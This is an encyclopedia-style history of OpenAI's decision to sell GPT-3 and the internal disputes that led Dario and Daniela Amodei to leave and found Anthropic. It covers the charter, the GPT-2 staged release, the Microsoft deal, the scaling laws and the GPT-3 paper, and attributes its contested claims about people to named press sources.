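# The dispute over commercializing GPT-3 and the departures that founded Anthropic

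## OpenAI before GPT-3

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. In June 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, a program that writes text. That December, Dario Amodei, the vice president of research who had led the work on GPT-3, resigned with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI. In a 2026 Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin trace the departures to concerns about safety and a struggle over "power and credit". They rely on anonymous interviews with current and former employees of both companies and with people close to the leaders. People still dispute how far the sale of GPT-3 caused the break, and much of the argument concerns promises OpenAI made before GPT-3 existed.

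### Language models and "AI safety"

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. It produces whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the input. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to improve its predictions. Larger models, which have more parameters, generally write better, and by early 2020 OpenAI's researchers had found that the improvement followed a predictable curve.

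A developer can share such a model in two ways. It can publish the parameters, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model, modify it and keep it permanently. Or it can keep the model on its own servers and offer an application programming interface (API), through which customers send text and get text back without receiving the model itself. With an API, the developer can charge for access, monitor how customers use the model and cut them off.

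"AI safety" was a looser term. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei helped write while he worked at Google, used it narrowly, to mean preventing accidents, or "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises when designers give a system the wrong objective or make mistakes in how it learns. The paper supported work on security, fairness and policy but treated these as separate subjects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on catastrophic risks, used the term more broadly in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its write-up of a $30 million grant to OpenAI. There it meant any work toward reducing the potential risks of advanced AI, including deliberate misuse.

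In March 2019, OpenAI had around 100 employees in three areas: capabilities, safety (keeping systems "aligned with human values") and policy (OpenAI, 2019). It worried that very advanced systems might pursue badly specified goals, that malicious people might subvert deployed systems, and that the economy might grow out of control without making lives better. So an employee could think a model was far too weak to cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal and still object to selling it, because of what customers might do with it or because the sale might speed up a race toward stronger systems.

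OpenAI's employees voted each year on when they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. According to Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, half the lab bet that it would arrive within 15 years.

### The nonprofit, the charter and the capped-profit company

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors including Altman and Musk had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. They said they would encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world.

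The founders also wanted AI to be widely distributed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, with the phrase "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely". Open Philanthropy disagreed with the emphasis on distribution from the start. Its staff thought that wide access might reduce the risks of AI but might also increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 they were no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI, though they wrote that they would not be surprised by one later.

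In 2018 OpenAI published a charter setting out its principles. OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it expected to publish less of its research in future because of safety and security concerns.

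The best-known passage of the charter is the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore pledged that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" was close to reaching AGI first, OpenAI would give up the competition and help that project instead. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

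The clause concerns a rival's progress toward AGI and does not restrict when OpenAI may release or sell its own models. The charter also does not specify who judges a rival's value alignment or its chances of success. Still, employees took the charter seriously. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), summarizing Hao's reporting, described it as having acquired "a quasi-religious quality". OpenAI has since given up the promise to step aside, which Euronews (2026) found missing from the new principles the company issued that April.

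OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it could raise as a charity. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI LP could take investment and give employees something like start-up equity, but it limited how much investors and employees could earn. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Microsoft invested that summer.

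A hundredfold cap on returns would take effect only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. Its founders set the cap because they thought this was possible. OpenAI later explained in a strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

Control stayed with the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the charter came before their financial interests, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The rules OpenAI published covered payouts and conflicts of interest but did not require a board vote before the release of a model.

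In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could build the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. Fifteen months later it had a product on sale. The wording left room for this, since it described what OpenAI believed "today" and the company reserved the right to update its structure. But an employee who joined in the spring of 2019 had good reason to think sales were a long way off.

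### The people

In March 2019, the three employees on OpenAI's board were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. All three had been at OpenAI from the start. The five outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Musk had left the board in February 2018. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, ran applied AI and partnerships, the part of the company closest to customers.

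Dario Amodei declined to join OpenAI's founding team but came from Google in mid-2016. He was research director when GPT-2 appeared, and Altman agreed to make him vice president of research in 2019. Daniela Amodei had worked with Brockman at the payments company Stripe, and he recruited her to OpenAI. According to Hagey and Jin, she worked on engineering management and recruiting, and co-led the language project with Alec Radford, who laid the groundwork for the GPT models. Jack Clark was policy director. A group of staff who prioritized the risks of advanced AI gathered around Dario Amodei. Some colleagues called them "the pandas" because, according to a 2025 profile in Big Technology, he loves the animal.

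Karnofsky, the executive director of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the foundation's 2017 grant, which also gave him and one other director joint oversight of OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who was a technical adviser to the foundation. Karnofsky and Daniela married the year before she joined OpenAI. In 2019 and 2020, his wife and brother-in-law were both senior staff at OpenAI while he was a director with special responsibility for safety.

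### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first withheld a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though OpenAI admitted that a good sample took a few tries and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but released only a much smaller version. It said it feared that people would use the full model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news articles, impersonations and spam. It did not cite accidents, in the sense of Amodei's 2016 paper, as a reason.

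The announcement's seven authors included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever. They called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were not sure it was right. They acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for a discussion.

In February OpenAI had no timetable for the larger versions. In May it adopted what it called staged release, in which it would publish the versions from smallest to largest and look for harm after each step.

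| 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | Report on the release so far and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

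OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters, and older articles use those figures. The last release came on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. Meanwhile, four universities and research centers studied the larger versions, either under a non-commercial agreement or through what OpenAI called a secure sampling interface, which let them generate text without having the model itself. The interface worked much as the API later would, but on a small scale and without payment.

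The decision split AI researchers. The online magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Some people dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2 with a fellow student from Brown University, told the magazine that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text that such models had written. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual approach, which his own institute had also used, but asked "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

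The critics had a point about replication. In August, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken with more than five groups who had reproduced the model. But the defense Clark gave MIT Technology Review did not depend on keeping GPT-2 out of circulation. He argued that if researchers were ever to build AGI, they would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and since there were none, OpenAI had to create one. On that view, GPT-2 was practice, and its value would depend on how labs released later, stronger models.

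With the final release of GPT-2, OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which Clark co-wrote. The researchers had monitored public forums, including anonymous ones with a history of spreading disinformation. They saw people discuss misusing GPT-2 but found no sign of anyone with the skill or a plan to do it. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and most of it had died down by mid-May.

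Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by well-funded groups and governments, which do not plan their operations on public forums. There was also good evidence that the model could be used to do harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* described how researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 further on extremist writing and produced synthetic propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's new detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. One result favored release, since readers in a Cornell survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public.

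Nine months without visible misuse could later support the argument that the delay had helped by giving people time to prepare, or the argument that there had been little danger to begin with and the next model could be released sooner. The monitoring could not show which was right, because there was no comparison case in which OpenAI had published everything in February.

Solaiman and colleagues also anticipated misuse through APIs. They wrote that it was still hard to get consistently convincing text from a model without a person checking it, which gave someone an incentive to build "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale". Such a tool could allow people with no technical skill to misuse the technology. They called this "a substantial threat" whose timing was hard to predict. Seven months later OpenAI opened its own API. Unlike the open tool they had in mind, it admitted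 only customers OpenAI had approved, but how far approval and monitoring could prevent misuse was now a practical question.

### Deployment disputes and governance disputes

The argument over GPT-2 was a deployment dispute, a disagreement over whether, when and to whom a developer should release a model. A governance dispute is about who makes such decisions and what rules bind them, such as whether the chief executive can act alone or what the charter requires. Accounts of the events of 2020 often describe both as disputes about "safety" without distinguishing them.

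Disputes over deployment and disputes over who holds power do overlap. In a 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity." This was a rule about deployment, but all it specified was who would have the power to decide. Either kind of dispute can also occur without the other. An employee might accept selling GPT-3 to vetted customers but object to how Altman reached the decision, or might trust the leadership completely but think the release date was six months too early.

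Dario Amodei's position in 2020 shows why governance mattered to him. He directed the training of OpenAI's largest models and much of its computing power. According to Big Technology, he did not control when the company released those models, how it deployed them, how it handled personnel or how it presented itself publicly. If he disagreed with a release, he could try to persuade his superiors or to change who made the decision.

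## Disputes over leadership and the Microsoft deal, 2017 to early 2020

Dario Amodei considered leaving OpenAI at least twice before it had GPT-3 to sell, in 2017 and 2019. By early 2020 he had quarreled with other executives over layoffs, a fundraising scheme, Greg Brockman's role and a contract with Microsoft.

Much of the detail comes from two magazine investigations published in 2026. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the first for The New Yorker, and the blogger Zvi quotes many of its main passages in *OpenAI #16*. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (6 April 2026) describes the memos behind it, which Sutskever, Amodei and others had compiled. Amodei's private documents run to more than 200 pages under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI", according to the newsletter writer ope1 in *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*. Kevin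 Roose wrote the second investigation for The Atlantic in late September. He interviewed more than 150 people, according to Long Yue's Chinese-language summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* covers his book, *The AGI Chronicles*.

Roose reports that in the two years after the 2017 fundraising argument, Amodei started recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. If so, Amodei wrote close to the events, but after he had begun to distrust Altman. Farrow and Marantz concluded that his documents and Sutskever's contained a long series of alleged deceptions but no "smoking gun". A reader might dismiss any one of the alleged deceptions on its own.

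### The layoffs and the "countries plan"

Amodei and Brockman disagreed about AI before Amodei joined OpenAI. In early 2016, Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister and Holden Karnofsky, and Brockman often visited. According to a Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima, Brockman argued in a debate there that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers had to inform all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the most bullish views, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. Brockman came away believing that the two men did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI. Years later, he concluded that the exchange had shown a core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei joined OpenAI a few months after the debate, and at first he and Brockman stayed up late training AI agents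 to play video games.

In 2017 Universe, an early OpenAI project to train agents to play games and use computers as people do, was floundering. Elon Musk, then the main donor, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's important contributions. OpenAI then fired between 10 and 20 percent of its staff of 60, including one person who later co-founded Anthropic. The firings horrified Amodei, who thought them needlessly cruel. His complaint was about how the company's leaders treated people, not about the risks of AI, and it mattered the following year, when OpenAI had to settle who would run it.

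The fundraising argument began that autumn with a proposal for avoiding an arms race. Amodei had hired an ethics and policy adviser. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other like a Call of Duty villain* identifies the adviser as Page Hedley. Hedley told the leadership that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, could coordinate the AI companies and eventually help them and the US government work toward an international regime for advanced AI. Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed funds, and the proposal gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments.

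The idea became known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Roose, citing five people, attributes it to Brockman and Sutskever together. In his version, OpenAI would auction rights to its future AGI to the governments of the United States and other major powers. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies because of its importance to national security, so OpenAI might as well sell early and use the proceeds to build it. iFeng's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of Roose, describes a gradual change. The leaders first imagined an international consortium that would jointly develop AGI and share its benefits, and later considered having states such as the US, China and Russia pay to compete for priority in using it. When Amodei asked Brockman which governments he had in mind, Brockman named the nuclear powers of the UN Security Council,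 so as not to destabilize the world order.

Jack Clark, the policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Countries might all prefer that nobody paid OpenAI, but any country that refused would have to worry that a rival had bought the technology, so each would feel pressed to pay. Clark said the scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". Hedley, who had proposed cooperation to relieve that fear, was aghast. He recalled that nobody disputed his premise that they were discussing whether to sell "potentially the most destructive technology ever invented" to Vladimir Putin.

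Amodei regarded a sale to Russia or China as close to treason and considered quitting. Long describes an email that Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. In it, he wrote that the plan would worsen an arms race instead of easing it, might lead to human rights atrocities, and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. According to iFeng, he also argued that OpenAI might lose control over how the buyers used AGI. His most basic question was how OpenAI could still claim to serve all of humanity once it was trading future access for money.

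OpenAI rejects this account. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. OpenAI called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous", and Brockman has said that he was not serious. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since giving funders priority access is arguably not selling AGI. But it is hard to believe that the idea was only a joke. Farrow and Marantz cite several participants and documents from the time, and report that executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher heard the plan explained at a company meeting and thought it "completely fucking insane". Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in how people see OpenAI, but the evidence does not depend on him or on Amodei's private notes.

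The accounts disagree about how the plan ended. According to Farrow and Marantz, OpenAI dropped it within the month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers. According to Long's summary of Roose's account, OpenAI shelved the plan when Microsoft became involved, which would have left the idea in reserve for a year or more. Either way, more than two years before the API, Amodei had objected to selling access to AI. But in 2017 he was objecting to the sale of a hypothetical, immensely powerful system to rival states, which does not by itself imply that he opposed selling a text generator to software companies.

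### Altman's promises in 2018

Musk's exit in early 2018 left OpenAI without a clear leader. Altman stepped in and met with Amodei, and the two agreed that the staff had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and, according to Hagey and Jin, Altman made that promise.

Altman had also assured Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei learned of this when Brockman mentioned it in a meeting about OpenAI's reporting structure. Farrow and Marantz describe the arrangement as a "secret handshake deal" under which Altman would become chief executive and resign if the other two thought it necessary.

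All three parties confirm the pact, which makes it one of the best-supported facts in the dispute, but they disagree about what it meant. Altman disputes that he bargained for the job and says he became chief executive only because others asked him to. Brockman told Farrow and Marantz that the promise was informal, that he and Sutskever had objected to it, and that Altman had insisted out of pure altruism.

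Amodei had asked for his assurance because he did not want Brockman and Sutskever to have the final say. The power to remove Altman gave them a great deal of influence over what he did, although the two promises did not literally contradict each other, since the two men could hold that power without any authority over daily decisions. The pact also bypassed OpenAI's board, which was supposed to decide who led the organization. When the directors later found out, they were alarmed that the chief executive had in effect appointed a "shadow board". This was purely a governance dispute, because OpenAI did not yet have a language model that anyone would have paid for. It also gave Amodei a reason to doubt what Altman told him in private.

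### Brockman and the language project

Alec Radford's first GPT model made language the most promising direction at OpenAI. Brockman wanted to work on it, but Amodei, the research director, did not want him involved at all.

Amodei had a strong claim to the field. In 2017 he had circulated a 26-page internal essay, *Big Blob of Compute*, arguing that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale and that larger systems will be smarter. The essay helped turn OpenAI toward large language models. If he was right, whoever controlled the language project controlled OpenAI's most likely route to AGI. He had also come to see Brockman as power-hungry and reckless, according to Long's summary of Roose.

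Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario Amodei to let him join the project. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, told Brockman that he could not take part. Altman asked her whether some arrangement was possible, and she offered to give up her post rather than accept Brockman. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another solution. At a staff meeting, Dario then listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that senior executives were using his preferences in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

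Hagey and Jin report only one of the reasons on Dario's list, which was about who wanted to work with whom. Some of the others may have concerned safety. The leadership excluded Brockman, who was a co-founder, a board member and the chief technology officer, from the company's main line of research because the Amodeis, two managers below him, insisted on it. Later complaints by the Amodeis about Altman's and Brockman's power should be weighed against the siblings' own power.

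Amodei also felt he got too little credit. He told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had left him out.

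### Microsoft's billion dollars

In 2019 OpenAI became a company that could take investment, and that summer Microsoft put in $1 billion. Amodei's family objected to both steps.

Karnofsky, a director, opposed the new structure because he thought it severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to Farrow and Marantz, who cite notes from the time recording that he voted against it. They report that a lawyer for the board warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate, and that the official record then showed an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it supplied the minutes, but these cannot settle the matter because they are the record alleged to be wrong.

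Before OpenAI had begun to train GPT-3, Amodei's safety team feared that the model might reach the level of AGI, and this delayed Microsoft's investment for months, according to a profile in The Information that iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的"抽象"B面* (2026) translated. GPT-3 fell far short of AGI, but anyone who held this fear in 2019 had good reason to care what rights Microsoft would acquire, because Microsoft might have been able to use them within a year or two.

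Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. The first was to preserve the merge-and-assist clause, the charter's promise to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman agreed. In June, shortly before the deal closed, Amodei found that the contract now allowed Microsoft to block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he said later. When he complained, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei showed him the passage and read it aloud, and eventually made another colleague tell Altman directly that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

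The veto over mergers mattered because it could let Microsoft stop OpenAI from keeping its promise to assist a rival, even though OpenAI had not explicitly promised to merge with one. If another laboratory was likely to build AGI within two years and OpenAI judged it careful and well-intentioned, OpenAI would have to halt its own effort and hand over whatever was useful, such as its researchers, code and computing power. Amodei considered an acquisition the most likely way to do this, as Long reports from Roose, and with the veto, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft would have had a large financial reason to refuse, because it stood to earn many times its investment if OpenAI succeeded and would be deciding when AGI was close and its stake might be worth most.

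A veto would not have cancelled the whole clause. OpenAI could still have stopped competing on its own, shared its safety research or lent people to the other laboratory. Investors had also signed agreements putting the charter ahead of their financial interests, and OpenAI might have invoked these if Microsoft refused a merger the charter called for. Whether such a general commitment would override a specific veto depends on the wording of the contracts. Amodei's "eighty per cent" is best read as showing how much he cared about the clause, since the charter also covers the distribution of AGI's benefits, technical leadership and cooperation with other institutions, which a merger veto does not directly affect.

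Roose describes the negotiation differently. In Long's summary, Amodei insisted that Microsoft should have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI, and Altman told him that Microsoft would not accept this condition. Amodei became convinced that Altman had either given in to get the deal done quickly or never raised the point with Microsoft, and had then lied to him about it.

In The New Yorker's version, Altman accepts Amodei's demand and later denies that the contract contains a provision that is on the page in front of him. In Roose's version, Altman admits that the demand failed but allegedly lies about why. Both could be true if Altman first agreed, later blamed Microsoft and at some point also denied what the contract said, but neither account sets out that sequence. The contract and the colleague whom Amodei made confirm the provision could corroborate most of The New Yorker's version,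 but only people who took part in the talks with Microsoft would know whether Altman had raised the point. Amodei is the source of the quoted words in The New Yorker, and Roose explicitly presents the charge of lying as Amodei's belief. The accounts agree that Amodei made the clause a condition and that Microsoft ended up with a veto.

Other writers give the episode less prominence. Hagey and Jin do not mention Microsoft, although they describe the quarrels with Brockman at length. In a Japanese-language article, *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？*, Hao (2026) attributes Amodei's exit to a deep-rooted conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. The merger veto fits that account, because the clause was a safeguard against a race to AGI. It also fits an explanation based on trust, because Amodei objected to how Altman had handled the clause.

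Amodei did not resign over the veto, though in 2019 he considered moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose safety research he valued. He stayed at OpenAI for another year and a half. According to Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a Vietnamese article on Roose's book, he began meeting colleagues privately in 2020 to share his worries about the leadership, including the misrepresentation of the Microsoft talks and the plan to sell future AGI to governments.

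### The promotion and the plotting accusation

Later in 2019 Amodei asked Altman to make him vice president of research. Altman agreed, and in November he emailed the terms to the board. Amodei would report directly to Altman and receive the same public relations treatment as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

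These terms dealt with rank, credit and manners. Hagey and Jin report nothing in the email about Microsoft, the charter or decisions to release models. Amodei may still have cared about these issues, since an email announcing a promotion is an unlikely place to reopen a signed contract. But the email shows that a few months after the Microsoft deal, he was still willing to work for Altman and wanted a higher position under him.

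The truce lasted a few months. Altman then called Dario and Daniela into a conference room and accused them of plotting against him. In Hagey and Jin's account, he said they had encouraged colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

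Farrow and Marantz base their account on Amodei's notes. According to the notes, Altman said he had it on "good authority" that the pair were planning a coup, and Daniela "lost it" before fetching the executive. The magazine also cites a person briefed on the exchange, who recalled that Altman said, "I didn't even say that," and Daniela answered, "You just said that." Altman told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

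So Altman accepts that he made an accusation but disputes how serious it was. The two articles agree closely on the rest, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Hagey and Jin's anonymous sources may include the Amodeis or people who heard the story from them. Sources who were briefed on an exchange also may not have witnessed it. The difference between the charges matters because a board oversees its chief executive and needs to hear from senior staff, so it is proper for employees to send it criticism. Organizing a campaign to remove him would be more serious, especially when one of the directors was Daniela's husband.

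Altman may have had reasons for suspicion even if his specific claim was false. The Information reported that Amodei wrote memos on a computer not connected to any network and handed out printed copies instead of using Google Docs. While OpenAI still encouraged its researchers to share their work, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards", knowledge that could do harm if it spread, and made many of his team's code repositories and Slack channels private. These precautions made sense for someone who expected to build a dangerous technology, but they also made it hard for others at OpenAI to know what his group was discussing.

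Amodei's manner in arguments also caused resentment. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would simply declare a course of action morally right, and that invoking safety became a shortcut to winning any dispute, which irritated the teams that did not work on it. Another person, who had spoken with Amodei, said that from his side there was a new crisis every day, and that unless he threw a fit, Altman would do something else crazy within 24 hours. Long includes both recollections, which are compatible, since Amodei could have been right about some of the crises and still have worn his colleagues out.

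By March 2020 relations among the executives were so tense that Altman asked them to review one another. Brockman wrote a long review of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. Hagey and Jin do not say which processes he meant. Brockman first showed the review to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the fight grew so intense that Brockman at one stage offered to withdraw it. Two months before OpenAI described GPT-3, Brockman, its future president, and Daniela, one of the managers closest to the safety group, could not agree on whether her procedures were sensible precautions or obstruction.

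## GPT-3 and the product built on it

The product that OpenAI put on sale in June 2020 grew out of measurements its researchers had published in January. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports how well language models of many sizes predicted text outside their training data. Dario Amodei gave guidance throughout the project. Predictions improved smoothly as model size increased, and in May OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than the largest in the study.

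### The scaling laws

The researchers scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about 0.7 words for GPT-3. To calculate the loss, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next, and averaged this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it 10 percent would have a loss of 2.3.

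Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. Over that whole range the loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. For models with plenty of data and training time, they fitted this formula:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and token positions. Doubling *N* reduces the loss by 5 percent.

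With 1.5 billion parameters, the fraction in brackets is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the fraction is about 503 and the loss is 1.60. The typical probability the model gives to the right token therefore rises from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. These figures are only a rough guide to the real GPT-3, because the constants depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens, and 175 billion parameters is far outside the range Kaplan and colleagues measured.

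Similar laws held for data and computing power. Doubling the training data cut the loss by about 6 percent, and doubling the computing power, if used in the best way, cut it by about 3 percent. The network's arrangement hardly mattered by comparison. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which had 48 narrower ones.

The paper also advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. It favored a larger model even though adding data lowers the loss slightly faster than adding parameters does. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The review traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this recommendation.

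Amodei had argued since 2017 that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale. OpenAI now had equations for estimating, before spending the money, how much better a larger model would perform. The equations also showed how expensive progress would be, because each further 5 percent reduction in loss required twice as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, though they wrote that it must flatten out before the loss reached zero, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly.

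But the equations predicted only the loss. They couldn't predict whether a model with a loss of 1.6 would be able to translate, do arithmetic or write a convincing news story, so OpenAI had to build one to find out.

### GPT-3 in May 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 as having 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier language model, excluding "sparse" models, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time. According to the paper's list of contributions, Amodei designed and led the research, and Kaplan and McCandlish used the scaling laws to guide decisions about the model's size and data.

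The team trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. About 60 percent of the training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 22 percent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest came from books and the English Wikipedia.

Training the largest model took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day at a million billion operations per second. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which for GPT-3 comes to about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. Microsoft supplied the hardware. When the team discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, they could not afford to train the model again, so they estimated the effect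 on each test and found it negligible for most.

The most important result was few-shot learning. Before GPT-3, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular job, such as answering questions or classifying reviews, usually had to collect thousands of examples and train the model further on them. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples in the prompt, the text the model is asked to continue, and the model would follow their pattern without any change to its parameters. The prompt could hold about 2,000 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks. Brown and colleagues called it one-shot learning when the prompt contained a single example, and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction.

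One of the researchers' prompts was for correcting grammar. It began with the label "Poor English input" and the sentence "I eated the purple berries." The next line had the label "Good English output" and the corrected sentence. The researchers then added another faulty sentence, "The patient was died," and the second label with nothing after it. GPT-3 wrote "The patient died." Nobody had programmed it to correct grammar, and a user could get it to do something else by typing different examples. It also made mistakes that a careless reader could miss. In a sentence about renting a house cheaply, it fixed the grammar but dropped the word "cheap".

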